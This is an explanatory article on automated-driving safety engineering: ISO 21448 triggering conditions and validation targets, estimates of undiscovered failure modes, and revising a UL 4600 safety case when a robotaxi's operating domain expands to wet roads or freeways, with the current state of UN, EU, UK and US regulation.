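Combinatorial tests can only combine conditions that someone has listed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers how a developer compiles that list, deals with each condition on it, and judges the risk from conditions that nobody has found. The standard applies to driving automation levels 1 to 5, and its introduction singles out systems that use machine learning as ones for which hazards from such conditions are relevant.

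### From a scenario to an injury

A developer might want to extend a robotaxi's permitted operation from dry roads to wet ones. In one possible test, the car heads east along a two-way street just after sunrise, following a shower. The low sun ahead makes the wet asphalt shine as brightly as the painted centre line. The car stops detecting the line, mistakes a strip of tar to the left of the line for the lane boundary, and drifts towards oncoming traffic.

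In ISO 21448, the scenario is the whole sequence of scenes, including the street, the weather, the traffic and the car's goal. The triggering condition is the feature of the scenario that sets off the problem, here low sun behind a wet lane marking. It exposes a functional insufficiency. This may be a performance insufficiency, if the camera and its software cannot tell paint from glare, or an insufficiency of specification, if nobody specified what the car should do when it loses the line. The hazardous behaviour is the drift to the left. The hazard is a car partly in the wrong lane, and it becomes a hazardous event if another vehicle is approaching. Harm means physical injury, so vehicle damage alone does not count.

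The car had the insufficiency before the expansion, but dry roads never exposed it. Widening the ODD can therefore make a car hazardous without any change to its software. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives a similar example of a cruise control whose radar has a narrow field of view. The system works as intended on some roads, but on a bend it detects a slower car ahead too late.

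The same object can create two triggering conditions, each exposing a different insufficiency. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023), a German Aerospace Center (DLR) critique of the standard, gives the example of plates of ice on top of a lorry. The ice lying on the lorry is one condition, because a car that cannot recognise the load may follow too closely. The ice falling off is another, because a car with a badly specified evasive manoeuvre may react wrongly. In both cases, the ice can injure the passengers.

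Putze and colleagues also found that the standard's definitions are circular. The standard defines a triggering condition by the hazardous behaviour it contributes to, but never defines hazardous behaviour, and its diagrams explain that behaviour in terms of triggering conditions. They propose starting from harm and working backwards, so that hazardous behaviour is any behaviour that can lead to a hazard. Without a fix of this kind, two teams could examine the same car and disagree about what counts as a triggering condition.

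### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| Area | Known? | Hazardous? | Example for the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | A dry lane marking at noon, which the car follows correctly |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Low sun behind a wet marking, once engineers have found the problem |
| 3 | No | Yes | The same scenario before anyone has found it |
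| 4 | No | No | A shop sign reflected in a puddle, which nobody has tested but the car would ignore |

ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the aim as proving that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. When engineers discover the low-sun scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1. Scenarios can also move the other way, since a network retrained to detect wet markings might become worse at detecting faded dry ones.

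Allowing wet roads brings many scenarios into the ODD at once. The developer will know some of them from experience or from other companies' accidents, but many will start out unknown, and nobody can tell whether an undiscovered scenario is hazardous (area 3) or not (area 4).

### The order of work

Betschinske and colleagues summarise the process clause by clause. The developer specifies and designs the system (clause 5), then identifies hazards and sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk (clause 6). The developer then searches systematically for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions (clause 7). If the risk looks too high, the developer modifies the system or restricts its use (clause 8) and returns to clause 5. Otherwise the developer plans verification and validation (clause 9), tests known scenarios (clause 10), explores unknown ones (clause 11) and reviews whether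 the evidence supports a release (clause 12). Clause 13, which ISO added in the 2022 edition, covers monitoring in operation.

The table applies this sequence to the robotaxi. The division between old and new work is an inference from what each clause covers.

| Step | Redo when wet roads join the ODD | Usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Specification (5) | ODD text; wet-road requirements for sensors and brakes | Requirements that water does not affect |
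| Hazards and criteria (6) | Judgements of severity and control; human benchmark | List of hazardous behaviours |
| Triggering conditions (7) | Search for the effects of water, alone and with other conditions | Known insufficiencies and dry-road triggers |
| Modification or restriction (8) | Remedies for new triggers | Earlier remedies, if they still work in the wet |
| Test strategy (9) | Validation targets and mix of test routes | Justification of test methods that still apply |
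| Known scenarios (10) | Wet tests; dry tests again if the car has changed | Dry results for an unchanged car |
| Unknown scenarios (11) | Exploration on wet roads; estimate of remaining risk | Catalogue of past discoveries |
| Release (12) | Overall argument and recommendation | Parts that rest on evidence still valid |
| Operation (13) | Signs of wet-road trouble to watch for | Reporting and response process |

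The list of hazardous behaviours should need little revision because clause 6 does not limit the analysis to the ODD. Leaving the lane is dangerous on any surface, so the developer should already have listed it when the car drove only in the dry. Decisions about which behaviours need further analysis may require more revision. The developer can drop a behaviour if, for each hazard it creates, people can generally control the situation or nobody would be hurt. For example, engineers may have dropped a brief, unnecessary touch of the brakes because drivers behind could easily respond on dry asphalt, and they would have to reconsider that decision for wet roads.

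Hazards stay in the analysis at this stage even if they are rare. Putze and colleagues note that clause 6 ignores exposure, which is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and they criticise the standard for giving no general reason for this. As a service expands, even a condition found on only a few mornings a year therefore needs the analysis in clause 7.

That analysis probably accounts for much of the new desk work. Engineers have to consider how water affects the sensors, planning software, brakes and steering, and how it combines with conditions already in the ODD, such as low sun. They can move on if the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria and no known scenario poses an unreasonable risk to particular road users. A low average risk is therefore not enough if, for example, cyclists on wet roads face an unreasonable one.

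Under clause 8, the developer might improve the car's handling of glare, add a different sensor, or keep cars off eastbound streets after sunrise when the road is wet. The restriction may be the quickest remedy, but it reverses part of the expansion and works only if the company can reliably recognise the condition. The standard also lists handing over authority as a measure, but a rider-only robotaxi has no driver to take over.

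Any change to the car casts doubt on evidence gathered before it. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes in architecture or function can alter behaviour significantly, and that there is no standardised method for numerically weighting evidence from earlier systems. Engineers who change the lane detector to cope with wet roads may therefore have to repeat dry-road tests that would have remained valid if they had restricted the car's operation instead.

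Validation is also laborious because the developer must derive and test a separate target for each hazardous behaviour. Test routes must include each condition as often as the car will meet it in service, so adding wet roads changes the route plan. If the hazardous behaviour occurs during a test that allows no failures, the car fails. The developer cannot simply extend the test, because the extra chance to pass by luck would invalidate the stated confidence level.

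Each additional claim that needs its own test makes it more likely that a car that meets the permitted limit will fail at least one test by chance. A car whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance of passing a failure-free test at 95% confidence. If the developer runs separate dry and wet tests, and the car performs equally well in both, the chance of passing both the first time is 55%.

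ISO now marks the 2022 edition of the standard as due for revision, but it remains in force. ISO registered the revision project on 14 October 2025 and began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026.

### Finding and counting triggering conditions

Clause 7 lets developers choose how to search for triggering conditions. No mature method exists for searching systematically, according to Wan's master's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (2025), which had a supervisor at Mercedes-Benz. Wan built an ontology, a formal map of concepts and their relations, that links driving scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres. A tool uses it to generate triggering conditions automatically. With such a tool, a developer might add "wet surface" once and regenerate the list, though experts would still have to judge whether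 each result is plausible and dangerous.

Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, searched by hand for the triggering conditions of an emergency braking function on a robot vehicle with four laser sensors. The function's ODD was a one-way road with dry asphalt, clear weather and a stationary object at the end. The researchers added potential triggering conditions from a database to this ODD one at a time and discussed with specialists how each would affect perception, decisions and braking.

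Three rows from their analysis sheet show the level of detail. Severity runs from S0 to S3 and exposure from E1 to E4.

| Condition | Definition | Possible effect | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | Visibility under 0.5 km and precipitation over 5 mm per hour | Sensors detect the object too late | S2, E1 |
| Heavy fog | Visibility under 0.2 km | Fog looks like an object, so the robot brakes for nothing | S1, E2 |
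| Heavy rain | Precipitation over 7.6 mm per hour | The robot needs more distance to stop | S2, E1 |

In the rain example, the robot brakes when an object is closer than a minimum distance, which depends on the robot's speed, response time, possible acceleration during that time and braking strength. With the figures Expósito Jiménez and colleagues use (50 km/h, a one-second response, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s²), the minimum is about 40 metres. If rain reduced the braking to 3 m/s² (an illustrative value), the robot would need about 57 metres with the other figures unchanged. It would still start braking at 40 metres unless engineers had enabled it to detect rain and adjust the formula, which is the remedy their paper suggests.

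The number of triggering conditions depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides them. The database splits rain, snow and fog into light, medium and heavy, which gives nine conditions. Dividing each intensity in two would give 18, although the weather and the robot would be the same. A developer can use such a count to track progress while using one classification scheme, but comparing counts between companies would be misleading.

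Adding one condition at a time makes it easier to identify the cause of a problem, and Expósito Jiménez and colleagues present it as a simplification for the first iteration. This approach would miss the low-sun example if the car coped with glare on a dry road and with wet markings under cloud, but not with both together. As in combinatorial testing, analysts must therefore choose between a short list and one that includes interactions.

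Automatic generation can produce the combinations with little effort. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that creates layouts for a navigation program and runs them in a 3D simulation. If the program breaks a safety limit, the system flags the layout as an area 3 scenario and records it with the test results, so that engineers can reproduce the failure and cite it in a safety case. Such a generator can reveal failures that nobody expected, but it builds its layouts from a vocabulary of features such as occlusion, clutter and narrow passages. If that vocabulary does not include reflective tar, the tests will not reveal that tar can look like a lane marking.

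### From conditions to validation targets

Once developers know the triggering conditions, they need to decide how often the car can be allowed to mishandle them. An annex to ISO 21448 gives an example that derives an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour from an acceptable rate of harm, using the probabilities of exposure, controllability and severity.

Putze and colleagues identify three faults in the example. First, its probabilities leave out earlier steps in the chain. The chance of a severe injury, for instance, should depend on what the car did as well as on whether anyone could control the situation. Second, the example treats one hazardous behaviour as the only cause of the harm, when all causes together have to stay within the limit. Third, it assumes the probabilities are known from field data, although they can differ between driving systems.

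Their replacement adds up every known combination of triggering condition *T*, hazardous behaviour *B* and hazardous event *E* that could lead to harm *H*:

P(*H*) ≤ Σ P(*T*) × P(*B* | *T*) × P(*E* | *B*, *T*) × P(*H* | *E*, *B*, *T*)

Each term is the probability of meeting the condition multiplied by the probability of each later step, given everything before it. The sum is an upper bound because it may count an injury more than once if several combinations occur together.

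Suppose the robotaxi's limit is one injury per 100 million miles, and all other known combinations account for 0.8. The car meets low sun behind a wet marking once every 1,000 miles and drifts left in one of every 1,000 such encounters. An oncoming vehicle is present in one of every 20 drifts, and one in ten of those events injures somebody. The new combination then adds 0.5 injuries per 100 million miles, raising the total to 1.3.

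To stay within the limit, the car may drift in no more than one encounter out of 2,500. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 7,500 encounters without a drift, or 7.5 million miles of ordinary driving. The developer could instead reduce the risk from another combination and allow more from this one. All the conditions in the ODD share one fixed limit, so adding a condition can make the requirements for the others stricter.

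Terms already in the calculation may change as well. In the ice example, the chance that a lorry is in front depends on the ODD and on the routes the car usually takes, and it would be higher for a system restricted to traffic jams. Putze and colleagues conclude that each probability needs either validation for the system in question or a reason why validation is unnecessary. A company that moves from city streets to highways therefore can't assume the exposure figures in its earlier calculation still hold.

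Putze and colleagues point out that clauses 6, 7 and 9 of ISO 21448 allow developers to assess every risk qualitatively, even though the standard's examples of acceptance criteria are quantitative. Their formula assumes that harm arises only from combinations somebody has identified, so the risk in area 3 has to be estimated some other way.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The usual method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who needed something like it for their work on German Enigma ciphers. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) explains that the Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

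If a test fleet records 1,000 events in which a car behaved hazardously, and 30 triggering conditions appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next event will have a new triggering condition is 30/1,000, or 3%. The estimate comes from treating each recorded event in turn as the next one and checking whether its triggering condition appears among the other 999. For 30 of the 1,000 events, it does not.

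If a kind has probability *p*, its chance of appearing exactly once in *n* events is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Dividing by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), which is nearly *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that the kind is absent from all *n* events and then appears in the next one. Summing over all kinds gives the estimate. Its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017).

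The 3% applies to events, not miles. If the fleet has one event every 5,000 miles, it should expect a new kind about every 167,000 miles. The estimate does not show how severe the new events will be or how many kinds remain. Three undiscovered conditions that each cause 1% of events give the same 3% as 30,000 conditions that each cause one event in a million.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as new. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest treating a failure as new if existing remedies would not fix it. By that standard, failing to read a wet road arrow in low sun would not be new if the fix for lane markings also covered arrows. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to conditions that have appeared too rarely for a machine-learning system to handle reliably. This seems useful for cars,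 since one successful drive through floodwater would hardly justify calling floodwater familiar.

A developer who checks the estimate every week and stops testing when it looks low enough may stop in a week when it is low by chance. Li and colleagues give an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. On recorded sessions of AI coding agents, their bound was tighter than those from Good–Turing methods, including one that makes no allowance for repeated checking. They did not test it on vehicles.

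Road data would also violate these methods' assumption that observations are independent draws from one distribution. A thousand events from the same rainy week on the same streets will probably include many repeats and few singletons, so the estimate will be too low for a full year. A software change during the test causes a different problem, because events before and after it come from different versions of the system.

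For the same reason, an estimate from one city does not carry over to another. Suppose the 3% comes from a dry city, and the company moves to a wet one where 10% of events have wet-road triggers that never occurred in the first. If the other 90% follow the old pattern, the chance that the first event in the new city is of a new kind is 0.9 × 3% + 10%, or 12.7%. The company could not have predicted this from the first city's log. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where the test and deployment distributions differ in a known way, but reweighting can help only with conditions that the test could have produced, and the dry city's log contains no wet-road events.

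### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the number of undiscovered conditions may be so large that finding and fixing them one by one makes little difference. In a talk, Koopman (2018) compared two cars that each have an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. Both drive a billion test miles, and engineers fix every surprise they see. The last row of the table adds the Good–Turing estimate each developer could expect.

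| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of each kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in the test | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Result of fixing them | With luck, no surprises left | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |
| Good–Turing estimate after the test | Almost 0% | About 99% |

Both developers would record about 1,000 surprises, and their cars would have had identical safety records before the fixes, but with a heavy tail almost every surprise would be the only one of its kind. A developer can therefore use the Good–Turing estimate to tell which case it is closer to, though only after collecting many events. At one event per million miles, that takes far more driving than most test programmes could manage.

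If expanding operation to wet roads adds a few dozen triggering conditions, the developer can expect to find most of them and finish the work. If it adds tens of thousands of very rare ones, testing in the wet will keep revealing new kinds of failure, and the developer will have to decide how much of that risk to accept. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) makes a related criticism of industry safety standards: their terminology emphasises specifically identified hazards, even though a driverless car operates in an open world. This criticism applies less to ISO 21448 than to most standards because clause 11 deals with unknown scenarios, but the developer still has to produce a credible estimate for them.

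Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, adds that common objects can combine into a rare situation. People, poles and stop signs are common, but a vehicle should respond differently to a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign than to a road worker holding a portable one. He also describes gaps between familiar conditions. A system trained on dry and wet roads may have no suitable response to a damp one, and might arbitrarily treat it as either. In his view, more vehicles, miles and cities increase exposure to such cases, and retraining on a known case does not always fix the problem.

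One objection is that the idea is too vague to test. Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, complain that the "long-tail challenge" has no rigorous definition or analysis of its properties. Koopman's 100,000 surprises are illustrative, not measured, and his slide put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The argument shows that a billion miles of testing and fixing could fail to make a car much safer, but not that it would.

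The calculation also assumes that each fix removes only one surprise. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), an earlier statement of the problem, Koopman accepts that engineers can generalise from what they see to whole classes of unusual situations. Suppose the 100,000 surprises form 1,000 families of 100, and fixing any member fixes the whole family. After a billion miles, the developer would have seen about 63% of the families, and the fixes would extend the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 2.7 million. That gain is much larger than 1%, but more than a third of the original risk would remain. How well fixes generalise may therefore matter as much as the number of conditions.

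Developers can also try to assess rare events without waiting for them to happen. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* considers how to devote more of a testing budget to rare failures while still estimating how often they would occur in normal operation. Kodiak, a developer of driverless vehicles, claims that its probabilistic risk model can calculate collision rates for scenarios too rare to capture in road tests alone. Both approaches are well suited to rare combinations of known quantities, such as a short following distance and sudden braking, but help less with conditions nobody has thought to model.

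Robotaxi companies rely on people to handle some of the remaining situations. Koopman regards remote assistance as the industry's tacit admission that it cannot train for every edge case, and he considers it a reasonable solution if companies can make it safe. The remote assistant must understand the situation, have enough time and control to resolve it, and avoid making a dangerous mistake. But the car must first detect that it needs help. If it has low confidence in the lane's position, it can slow down and request assistance, but if it misidentifies a strip of tar as the centre line with high confidence, it will keep driving.

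## Revising a UL 4600 safety case when the domain widens

To show that a robotaxi is safe enough to carry passengers, the developer has to connect hazard analyses and test results in a safety case. UL 4600 sets out what that case should cover. The case applies only to the stated ODD, so a developer who widens the ODD has to work out which parts of the argument still hold.

### How UL 4600 works

The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, which UL (2023) issued on 17 March 2023. Its main change was to add examples for self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

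The argument in a safety case explains why the evidence is enough to support each claim. For example, a developer might claim that a car detects stopped vehicles early enough to brake for them. The evidence could be measurements of detection range and braking. The argument would be that the detection range is longer than the car's stopping distance at the highest speed in its ODD. If the ODD later includes faster roads, the measurements remain correct but the argument may fail.

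UL 4600 does not prescribe a test mileage. When Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published the first edition, it said the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and does not cover road testing or acceptable risk levels. The publisher still called the standard "non-prescriptive" when it issued the third edition. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're not standardizing the product". A company that adds freeways therefore has to decide how much freeway testing it needs and defend that decision.

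The developer also has considerable freedom to define what counts as safe. Koopman and Widen explain that under UL 4600 a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk meets the safety case's definition of acceptable. That definition applies to the vehicle's overall risk rather than to each risk separately. The standard highly recommends adding the individual risks together, and a wider ODD adds more risks to the sum.

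Much of the standard consists of lists of prompt elements, which are topics for developers to consider. Each is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and developers have more freedom to omit those with lower grades. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from a draft of the first edition. To support a claim that perception works acceptably, a developer must report how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that are not there, but other relevant measures are optional.

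Developers can skip topics that do not apply to their vehicle, but a wider ODD may make those topics relevant. A company whose cars never left surface streets could reasonably have dismissed high-speed merging in a sentence. When it adds freeways, it must revisit the topics it skipped as well as the claims it made. ULSE warns that the standard's topic lists are not exhaustive and expects design teams to add whatever their own ODD makes relevant.

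After launch, developers check the safety case against safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements from the vehicles and the organisation that runs them. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that UL 4600 requires SPIs, but that people who propose an indicator often don't say how it contributes to safety. They suggest adding "meta-SPIs" to monitor whether the indicators perform as expected. Edge Case Research (2020), Koopman's company at the time, says SPIs should show whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected.

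Safety indicators may also need adjusting for new roads. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises regulatory documents about vehicles, describes European Commission research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But a car covers a 10-metre gap in 0.9 seconds at 25 mph and in only 0.34 seconds at 65 mph, so a warning distance that suits city streets could be far too short for a freeway.

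### Adding freeways to a surface-street safety case

Change impact analysis identifies everything that a proposed change could affect. Suppose a robotaxi's ODD covers surface streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, in dry weather and rain, and its developer wants to add freeways with a limit of 65 mph. The claims and figures below are hypothetical. They assume the car's software can already drive on freeways, so only the ODD changes.

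| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The doors stay locked while the car is moving | Untouched | The lock works the same way on any road, and its tests already cover 65 mph |
| Only approved staff can install a release | Untouched | Road type has no effect on access to the software |
| The car stops for red lights on surface streets | Untouched | The streets and the software are the same |
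| The car detects stopped vehicles early enough to brake | Reconfirm | Stopping takes more distance |
| After a failure, the car can reach a safe place to stop | Reconfirm | A freeway may have no shoulder |
| Backup steering and power last until the car has stopped | Reconfirm | Reaching a safe place may take longer |
| The car's total risk is acceptable | Reconfirm | Freeway crashes add to the total |
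| The car merges without forcing others to brake hard | New | The old ODD had no freeway ramps |
| The car avoids tyre debris at 65 mph | New | The old tests stopped at 45 mph |
| Passengers can wait safely if the car stops on a shoulder | New | The old ODD had no freeway shoulders |

If the developer also changed the driving software, engineers would have to repeat some of the street tests that support the third claim, but the claims about door locks and staff access would probably still hold.

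Each of the four claims marked "reconfirm" depends on speed through an assumption elsewhere in the argument. None of them mentions speed, so an engineer who searched the old safety case for the word would miss all four.

Stopping distance is the most obvious of these assumptions. Suppose that the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs

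*d* = 0.5*v* + *v*²/8

metres to stop. That is about 61 metres at 45 mph and 120 metres at 65 mph. If tests have shown that the car reliably detects stopped vehicles from 100 metres, it has 39 metres to spare on the fastest street in its ODD, but it is 20 metres short on the freeway.

The developer could extend the detection range to more than 120 metres, which may require different sensors and would reopen the claims that depend on them. It could instead limit the car to 55 mph, at which the car needs a range of only 88 metres. The car would then be slower than much of the traffic, so the developer would need a new claim about vehicles approaching from behind. The developer could also exclude rain on freeways, because braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road reduces the required range at 65 mph to 67 metres. It would then have to show that the car can recognise when rain starts and leave the freeway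 safely.

Other claims in the safety case assume that a safe stopping place is nearby. On a street, a car with a failing computer might reach the kerb within ten seconds, and the developer might have provided 20 seconds of backup steering and power. Crossing a half-mile bridge with no shoulder takes 28 seconds at 65 mph, or 45 seconds if the car slows to 40 mph, so the same backup system may be inadequate there. If the developer allows the car to stop in its lane instead, engineers have to estimate how often a fast vehicle will hit it from behind.

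A stop on the freeway also affects remote assistance and passenger care. A car on a quiet street can wait for a remote worker to answer, and an impatient passenger can usually step out onto the pavement. Waiting in a freeway lane is dangerous, and getting out may be even more dangerous. The company may therefore need to revise its passenger instructions, its training for remote workers and its arrangements for recovering the car.

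Sensor range matters behind the car as well as ahead. If the robotaxi joins the freeway at 45 mph while traffic in the lane is moving at 65 mph, a vehicle behind gains about 54 metres on it in six seconds. A rear sensor that was good enough for changing lanes on a street may not detect that vehicle soon enough. The evidence about lane changes therefore also needs checking, even if it looked unrelated to freeways.

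### What makes reuse possible

A modular safety case lets the developer keep some of these effects local. Each module supports its own claim and states the conditions under which it holds. A braking module, for example, might support the claim that the vehicle can stop within a maximum distance at given speeds and on given road surfaces. Engineers who replace the brakes can revise that module alone if the claim still holds. If the claim changes, they also have to examine every module that relies on it.

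This works only if the stated conditions are complete. In the freeway example, the remote-assistance module might rely on an unwritten assumption that the car can wait in its lane. The module would look reusable because its text contains nothing about street type or speed.

Companies often keep one general argument structure and fill it in as deployment progresses. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes one built around UL 4600. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, distinguishes the reusable framework from the safety case for each stage, which may use only part of the framework. If the links between stages are unclear, an assessor may have to re-evaluate much of the case instead of only the additions.

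Developers also need traceability, meaning recorded links from each ODD element to the requirements, analyses, tests and claims that depend on it. Skoglund and colleagues apply criteria from ISO 26262 to ODD languages, including that each safety requirement must have a unique identifier, a status, a level of criticality, a clear scope and an owner. Each of their test cases contains a concrete ODD. With such records, engineers could change the maximum speed from 45 to 65 mph and list the tests whose conditions no longer match.

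How much review work engineers can safely skip depends on how completely the safety case links its claims to operating conditions. Suppose a vehicle's speed range widens, 200 of the 1,000 claims in its safety case depend on speed, and the links identify 190 of those. Engineers can then review 190 claims instead of 1,000, a reduction of 81%, but they will wrongly treat ten affected claims as unaffected. One of those ten could be the claim about backup steering. A sensible developer would probably use some of the time saved to look for missing links.

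Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes an attempt to automate this analysis. The automation is intended for three kinds of change: expanding a small ODD, moving a system from one region to another (such as Japan to Europe), and moving it into another field (such as taking a warehouse vehicle onto public roads). The German institute's researchers found no established methods for modelling and documenting ODDs in a way that suits safety engineering, and no guidance on how much detail to include.

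Their method starts with a metamodel, which defines the kinds of items a safety model can contain and how they can connect. Engineers use it to link elements of the environment to safety requirements. The institute's safety-engineering tool, safeTbox, can also link environmental elements to situations in a hazard analysis and to basic events in a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a larger one. When the ODD changes, an algorithm follows the links and lists the environmental elements and requirements that need attention.

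The metamodel also includes abstract concepts for comparing environments that share few details, such as "Humans at Risk", which covers both warehouse workers and pedestrians. A developer moving a vehicle from a warehouse to a street could use that concept to find requirements about avoiding people. But the developer could not assume from the shared concept that the old evidence is sufficient, because a child running from behind a parked car moves very differently from a trained worker in a marked aisle.

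Fraunhofer IESE reports that it has tested and refined its approaches in publicly funded projects and with industry customers. It expects them to reduce manual reanalysis, which is plausible, but *ODD Change Management* gives no measured saving in hours, cost or claims reviewed. The institute also sells training and services based on the method. The algorithm could not supply the 20 metres of detection range missing in the freeway example.

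*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) reports that ISO/TS 5083:2025, a newer technical specification for the safety of automated driving systems, similarly defines a safety case as proof of acceptable safety for particular features and environments. A case for surface streets therefore does not establish safety on freeways, even if the driving feature keeps the same name.

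The University of York's guidance, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), begins with the system's operating context and has a separate stage for operation outside it. Before freeways are added to that context, the developer has to show that the car will avoid them and can respond safely if it strays onto one. Once they are added, the developer has to show that the car can drive on them routinely, and to examine what happens at the new boundary, perhaps a road with a 75 mph limit.

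Some changes affect the safety case without altering the ODD. If each remote worker goes from helping 10 cars to helping 40, the roads and weather stay the same, but the claim about response times needs to be reviewed. Exponent recommends recording such changes in a concept of operations, a document describing how a service works from the user's point of view. For a robotaxi, it would cover how trips begin, what remote staff do and how the company expects the service to grow. Exponent suggests linking this document to the ODD and the safety case so that operational changes also prompt a review. Exponent sells this kind of work and offers no measurements of the benefit.

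### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted rules that require manufacturers to support automated driving systems with a safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The forum adopted two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to different treaties. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the forum's co-chair for this work said the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

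Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months to object. If more than one-fifth object, the regulation will fail. Otherwise it will take effect when the six months end, in January 2027 at the earliest, except in countries that have opted out.

*Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, says that countries in the relevant treaty are expected to begin incorporating some or all of the global technical regulation into national law. Any country that decides it cannot must explain why. The draft requires manufacturers to submit a valid safety case. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, adds that manufacturers must define the ODD and show that they have validated the system sufficiently for its intended scope.

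GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises draft UN guidance on moving a service to a new area. If the area falls within the existing ODD, the manufacturer might not need to modify the ODD, provided it has considered the area's conditions and environment. If traffic law or behaviour there differs from what the system has already handled, the manufacturer would have to amend the safety case. Under this wording, another suburb with familiar roads might need little new paperwork, but a city in a country with different priority rules would require an amendment even if its ODD description matched the original.

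It may be difficult to judge whether an area is familiar. In April 2026, WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed changing the test from "no new behaviours or traffic flows" to one that also covers traffic density and types of moving object. WMG also pointed out that the ODD does not define traffic behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Its version of the test would make it harder to treat a city with trams as familiar.

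Freeways are a simpler case because they lie outside an ODD limited to surface streets. To add them, the manufacturer would have to revise the ODD description and support the wider claim with evidence. The draft guidance does not set a number of tests or documents for such a change. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed introduction, which would make clear that the guidance neither adds to nor limits the legal requirements and that authorities should assess each safety case on its own merits.

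Manufacturers can also expect authorities to vary somewhat in what they examine and ask for until countries settle some open points in the rules. In September 2026, the UK reported that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group also listed a taxonomy for describing ODDs and improvements to the safety case requirements as future work.

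The EU regulates fully automated vehicles under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Authorities assess whether the manufacturer's "safety concept" addresses the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks (EUR-Lex). The European Commission (2025) has added guidance on the ODD and on the tests that authorities conduct. Under the EU's general type-approval law, a manufacturer must report changes to the details in its approval file. The authority then decides whether to revise the approval, extend it or require a new one, and whether more tests are necessary.

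The rule for automated valet parking is more explicit. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) requires the operating manual to address changes to the ODD and include a process for assessing planned ones. The amendment is also intended to lift the small-series limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, but only for valet parking. Robotaxis on public roads remain under that limit, so a manufacturer that wants a large European fleet cannot remove the restriction by revising its safety case.

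In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 links authorisation to the locations and circumstances in which a vehicle will drive itself, so a developer that wanted to add motorways would need an authorisation that covered them. The Act leaves much of the detail about evidence to later regulations. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed a chapter on safety cases, with comments open until 31 July 2027. American developers therefore have no equivalent federal duty for now, though states such as California set their own permit conditions.

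### Paperwork and confirmation bias

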